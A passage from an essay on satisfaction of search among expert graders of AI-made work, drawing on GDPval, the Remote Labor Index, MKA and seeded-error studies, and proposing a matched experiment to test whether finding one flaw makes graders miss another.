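The cause is clearer than in most such experiments. Students could test all three hypotheses without drawing a chart, and those who had hypotheses often never drew one. Missing the gorilla this way is more like a search error than inattentional blindness in the strict sense, because the gorilla was never in front of them. Telling students to plot the data before testing anything would probably have been enough to reveal it.

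Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected to Yanai and Lercher's conclusion that scientists should also explore data without a hypothesis. They argued that nobody can, because even a vague hunch about what might be interesting guides where a person looks. They also thought the gorilla was a poor stand-in for a discovery, because it has nothing to do with steps or body mass. A meteorologist who misses a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing of scientific interest. What people notice depends on the question they are trying to answer, so radiologists told to look for an animal in the scan would presumably find the gorilla.

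Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied that they were recommending exploring a rich data set with an open mind instead of, or in addition to, testing a specific hypothesis. In *Data bias*, Felin and colleagues answered that data mean nothing until somebody asks a question about them. They disagree about how science makes discoveries, but both sides agree that a narrow question draws attention away from whatever it leaves out.

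The comparison with a cloud does not hold for someone checking a data set, because real health records don't form a picture of an animal. The gorilla proves that somebody made the numbers up. A reviewer who confirmed the three hypothesis tests without plotting the data would have approved an analysis of people who do not exist. Felin and colleagues' argument suggests asking the reviewer whether the data look real as well as whether the calculations are right.

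## Expert graders of AI-made work

AI companies increasingly test their models on the kind of work professionals are paid to do. A slide deck or an architect's drawing can't be scored with an answer key, so the companies pay people who work in the field to judge it. Like radiologists and code reviewers, these graders may be more likely to miss other faults once they have found one. How much harm this does depends on what the graders have to decide.

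### What graders have to decide

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. AI models attempt the same request, and other experts in the occupation rank the deliverables and write down their reasons. The deliverables are unlabeled, but a model's habits can reveal which model made the work. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

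An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes that professionals took to do the work. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting cases where one saw a tie and the other picked a winner as half an agreement.

Grading is much faster in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 freelance projects such as product designs, animations and floor plans. Graders compared an AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The projects had taken freelancers 29 hours on average. Graders had up to 20 minutes and used 11.4, because the AI deliverables often had "glaring errors that are easy to spot". Their instructions were to stop early and fail the project if they found a flaw that made the work unusable. In a separate task, graders had up to 30 minutes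 to choose the better of two AI deliverables.

Other benchmarks, such as Google DeepMind's *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), use a rubric, a written list of criteria that the grader judges one at a time. MKA has 200 tasks that depend on reading drawings, maps, scans and charts, with an average of 71 criteria per task. An AI grader does the routine scoring. To check it, three experts graded each of 50 deliverables without knowing which model had made it, and gave a pass or fail and a written reason for every criterion they judged.

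| Benchmark | What the grader decides | Average time | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPval** | Which deliverable is better, and why | 109 minutes (first grading) | 71% |
| **Remote Labor Index, acceptance** | Whether a client would accept the AI's work | 11.4 minutes | 94.4% |
| **Remote Labor Index, comparison** | Which of two AI deliverables is better | 17.4 minutes | 56.9% |
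| **MKA** | Pass or fail on each criterion | Not given | 99.8% |

### When one flaw is enough

Stopping at the first flaw does no harm if that flaw alone is enough to reject the work, as when a client can't open the file. The acceptance score in the Remote Labor Index requires only a yes-or-no judgment, so the instruction to stop early saves time without affecting the score, provided the flaw really does justify rejection. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by regrading 50 randomly chosen projects themselves, and found no case where graders had wrongly rejected the AI's work.

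Stopping at the first error is riskier when both deliverables are flawed. The best AI system in the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably, so almost every comparison of two systems involved two failed deliverables. The grader had to say which was closer to acceptable, and that depends on all the flaws in both.

Satisfaction of search is also riskier when the first flaw is cosmetic. GPT-5 lost comparisons in GDPval mainly because of formatting. Black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. A grader who notices black squares on the first page may then miss a wrong total, which would matter more to a client. When the researchers told the model to check its layouts, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

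Finally, graders' work is sometimes used to produce a list of faults. Mazeika and colleagues analyzed the graders' written reasons from about 400 evaluations to find out why AI deliverables fail. They found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. That is an average of only 1.14 types of fault per deliverable. A grader who stopped at a corrupted file could not have reported that the drawing inside it was also poor, so the percentages probably understate how common some faults were. GDPval's analysis of losses has a similar gap because it gave only one reason for each loss. A company that fixed everything on such a list could still be left with faults that the graders never reached.

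### How an extra flaw can help

In a comparison, satisfaction of search could even favour the worse deliverable. Suppose two deliverables, X and Y, contain the same serious error, and X also has an obvious flaw. Graders catch the serious error 60% of the time in Y. In X, where they find the obvious flaw first, they catch it only 50% of the time. If catching it in one has no effect on catching it in the other, there are four possible results:

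| Where the grader notes the serious error | Calculation | Share of gradings |
|---|---|---|
| **In both** | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
| **Only in Y** | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
| **Only in X** | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| **In neither** | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |

Both X and Y contain the serious error, but it counts against Y alone in 30% of gradings and against X alone in 20%. Both figures would be 24% if graders had caught it 60% of the time in each. So when X's obvious extra flaw is too trivial to affect the ranking, X will win more often than Y because of that flaw.

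The bias is harder to see if the obvious flaw does count against X. Suppose graders prefer Y whenever the serious error doesn't decide the comparison. X then wins 30% of the time, when it should win 24%. Its score is too high, but this would be unlikely to raise suspicion because X still loses most comparisons.

The numbers are invented, though lay searchers showed a loss of about ten points in the forest scenes with hidden faces. The weakest assumption is that catching the error in X is independent of catching it in Y. A grader who spots the error in Y will probably check whether X has it too, as developers found a second missing check after reading a comment about the first. This extra checking would move gradings from "only in Y" or "only in X" to "in both" and shrink the bias. Judging two deliverables side by side may therefore be safer than scoring each separately, at least for errors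 that both contain.

### What graders catch

The few experiments with seeded errors suggest that professionals miss most of the faults in AI-made work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

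Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a flawed plan for a data analysis and a notebook of the results (a document that combines code, results and text). The analysis covered which employees used an AI assistant, and whether those who used it more spent more time in meetings and on email. Participants corrected the plan and critiqued the notebook without using AI. Only five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers.

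The researchers had seeded eight defects, five in both documents and three only in the notebook. The last column of the table is the share of all possible pairs of participants in which both raised the defect or neither did.

| Seeded defect | Raised by (of 20) | Pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|
| **People who never used the assistant are left out** | 14 | 56% |
| **Only one measure of use** | 12 | 49% |
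| **Compares departments but not levels of seniority** | 12 | 49% |
| **Bar chart of correlations as the main visual** | 8 | 49% |
| **Treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion** | 5 | 61% |
| **Chart's scale makes tiny correlations look large** | 3 | 73% |
| **Code does not do what the text claims** | 0 | 100% |
| **Text never says that there was no relationship** | 0 | 100% |

Participants raised an average of 2.7 of the eight issues. The two that nobody raised were in the notebook and required checking a claim against its evidence. The correlations there were about −0.005, which means no relationship, but the text discussed only what a high or a negative correlation would mean.

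People sometimes fail to report a defect that they understand. Participants raised the five shared defects 39 times in the plan, out of 100 opportunities, and 28 times in the notebook. In only 16 of the 39 cases did the same person raise the defect again in the notebook. In the other 23, they may have overlooked it, run out of time, or seen no point in repeating it.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested whether experts notice when an AI judge is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each aspect, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and analysed only the 26 changes that the experts could have recognised as wrong from the video. The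 experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

The graders disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the AI's correct ones. They caught 29% of the altered scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was altered and 17% where it was correct. This low rate doesn't show that they ignored what they had noticed, because a grader whose rating was already sound would be right to leave it alone when the AI's score was wrong.

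The errors in this experiment were in the judge's scores, but one video also contained a real error. Its narration put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct before the AI pointed out the mistake, and one had said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

Neither experiment tests whether finding one error lowers the chance of finding another. All of Ma and colleagues' participants saw the same eight defects, so nobody judged the misleading chart in an otherwise sound notebook. Dong and colleagues altered up to three scores per video, but they compared altered scores with correct ones, not with the same altered score when it was the only one in the video.

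### The nearest test is on AI reviewers

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on human graders of AI-made work. In the closest one, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) seeded 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and ran the altered papers through 12 AI review systems. Each altered copy had up to four errors, at most one each in its citations, numbers, mathematics and general argument. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant, ranging from a typo to an abstract that contradicted the paper.

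Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. That shows how hard each error was to find, but not whether finding one error made a system miss another. To test that, Zubeldia and colleagues would have needed copies with a single error for comparison, but every altered copy had at least three. Even a proper test on AI reviewers would be weak evidence about people, because there is no obvious reason to expect an AI system to share the habits of an expert who is short on time and has more reports to grade.

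### Agreement is not detection

Graders who all miss an error agree perfectly, so agreement, which benchmark designers often report as a sign of reliable grading, doesn't show that graders caught the errors. None of Ma and colleagues' participants noticed that the text failed to report the lack of a relationship, so every pair agreed on that defect. Pairs agreed only about half of the time on the defects that 12 people raised. Agreement still matters, because a ranking that changes with the grader is of little use.

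Agreement is also high when nearly every verdict is the same. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index deliverables at random, without opening any of them, would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951). The actual graders agreed 94.4% of the time, so their agreement rate doesn't show that they weren't guessing. The evidence for that is the researchers' own checks, which supported the graders' verdicts. When graders had to compare two AI deliverables, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

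In MKA, the three experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts because the criteria were objective checks, such as whether a figure fell within a stated range. The researchers had also limited the experts to the more heavily weighted criteria. All three could overlook an invented statistic in the report that no criterion covered, and their agreement would be just as high.

GDPval's 71% is harder to interpret because when two experts disagree, one may have found an error that the other missed, or they may have seen the same faults and weighed them differently. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost to a human. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the AI's work was better. In about 29%, the expert judged it unfit for use, including roughly 3% in which the expert judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In most of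 the rest, the expert called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. These ratings don't show how many faults either expert had found.

### A rubric is the grader's checklist

A rubric should help with some causes of satisfaction of search. A grader who has failed a report on one criterion must still give a verdict on the next, so finding a fault doesn't end the search. Each criterion also names what to look for and often gives the correct answer. In this way a rubric resembles the "yes" or "no" checklist that cut misses in the laboratory more than the checklists that did little for radiologists.

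MKA's rubrics are this precise because experts spent three to eight hours on each task, solving it themselves and writing down the answers. This method also limits the rubrics, because an expert can list what a good deliverable must contain but can't foresee every mistake an AI will add. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for the Remote Labor Index and dropped them because a design could technically meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

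A long rubric might make graders less likely to notice problems it doesn't list. When radiologists were asked to mark lung nodules, most missed a large breast mass, and a grader checking 71 rubric items also has a narrow task. Nobody appears to have tested this with graders. Adding a final question such as "Is anything else wrong?" may not help much, since radiologists who answered general questions about their search after each scan still missed the mass. Graders might do better to read the deliverable as a client would and write down any problems before opening the rubric.

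The number of failed criteria can also exceed the number of errors. Almost 30% of MKA's criteria depend on an earlier one, so one misread chart can cause a series of failures. A deliverable with ten failed criteria might contain anywhere from one mistake to ten.

AI graders can apply a rubric cheaply, but they also miss faults. MKA's AI grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts had marked as failed, often because it was too lenient with answers that were nearly right.

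### More than one pass

Several people who each search the whole deliverable will find more errors than one person would. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), four inspectors looked for usability defects in the same software. Each found between 16 and 34, and together they found 72, so even the best inspector found fewer than half. The first three had found only eight of the 30 defects the fourth reported. There were probably many more that nobody found.

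Extra review passes add more when they differ from one another. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, seeded 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from using systems that miss different errors.

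Litvak did not test human reviewers, but the same principle should apply to them. Like two readers of the same X-ray, two graders with the same training and instructions may well miss the same things. It would make sense to give them different jobs. For example, one could check every figure against its source and the other could judge whether the conclusions follow. Catching some errors takes a different kind of expert, because another dozen people like those who accepted the account of cell division would probably have accepted it too.

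All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had removed something from the paper, such as the statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. However carefully readers study the remaining text, they need to know what the paper should contain to notice that something is missing. A rubric can list what should be there.

Combining the results matters as much as collecting them. Suppose three graders judge deliverables X and Y independently, and each catches the serious error 60% of the time in Y and 50% in X:

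| How the error gets onto the final list | Caught in Y | Caught in X | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One grader decides** | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| **At least two of three must report it** | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| **Any of the three reports it** | 94% | 88% | 6 points |

A majority vote increases the bias in favour of X. Combining the graders' lists reduces it and catches far more errors, but also collects every false alarm, so someone would have to sort through the comments. Litvak's 11 leaderboard systems, for example, made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and Litvak did not check how many of those about unseeded problems were right.

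### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment needs matched cases, as in the radiology studies. Researchers could take a ten-page market report written by an AI and make four versions, one with an obvious flaw, one with a serious error, one with both and one with neither. The flaw might be a chart with unreadable labels on page 2, and the error a sales total on page 7 that leaves out one region.

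| Version | Unreadable chart | Wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | No | No |
| **Obvious flaw only** | Yes | No |
| **Serious error only** | No | Yes |
| **Both** | Yes | Yes |

They would do the same with many other reports. Each grader would see one randomly chosen version of each report, and all four versions equally often. Serious errors would then appear in half of the reports with an obvious flaw and half of those without one. This matters because faint faces in the forest experiment were less common in scenes with an obvious face, which may have taught people to stop searching sooner.

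The main comparison would be how often graders report the wrong total in the "serious error only" version and in the "both" version. It should include every grading, whichever fault the grader found first, because dropping cases would create an artefact. False alarms on the two versions with a correct total would show whether the bad chart had merely made graders more reluctant to report errors.

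The software should record when graders open each page, when they mark their first fault and when they finish. Subtracting the time they spend writing comments would show how long each grader kept searching after the first mark. If graders miss the total because they stop too soon, those who miss it in the "both" version should have searched for less time than those who miss it in the "serious error only" version, and many would never have reached page 7. If they spent several minutes on that page and still missed the total, more time would probably not help.

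Half of the graders should decide whether a client would accept the report, and the other half should list every fault. A loss that appeared only in the first group would mostly reflect graders sensibly stopping once they had enough evidence to decide. A loss in the second group would be satisfaction of search, which does the most damage when graders are meant to find every fault. Another group could use a rubric with a criterion for the sales total, to measure how much of any loss a rubric recovers.

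For each set of instructions, the experiment would need about 384 gradings of each version, or 1,536 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%. That is about 2,800 hours of experts' time at GDPval's 109 minutes per grading, or about 290 hours at the Remote Labor Index's 11.4 minutes. It would therefore make sense to start with short reports, even though errors may be easier to miss in long ones.

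A trial run with AI graders would cost much less, and researchers have already done part of it. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven AI models graded a project about earthquake data and seven copies of it, each with a different error deliberately added. In one copy, the script that was supposed to download data from the US Geological Survey generated random numbers instead. Six of the models gave that copy zero, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. Adding copies with two of the errors would test whether one error makes AI graders more likely to miss another.
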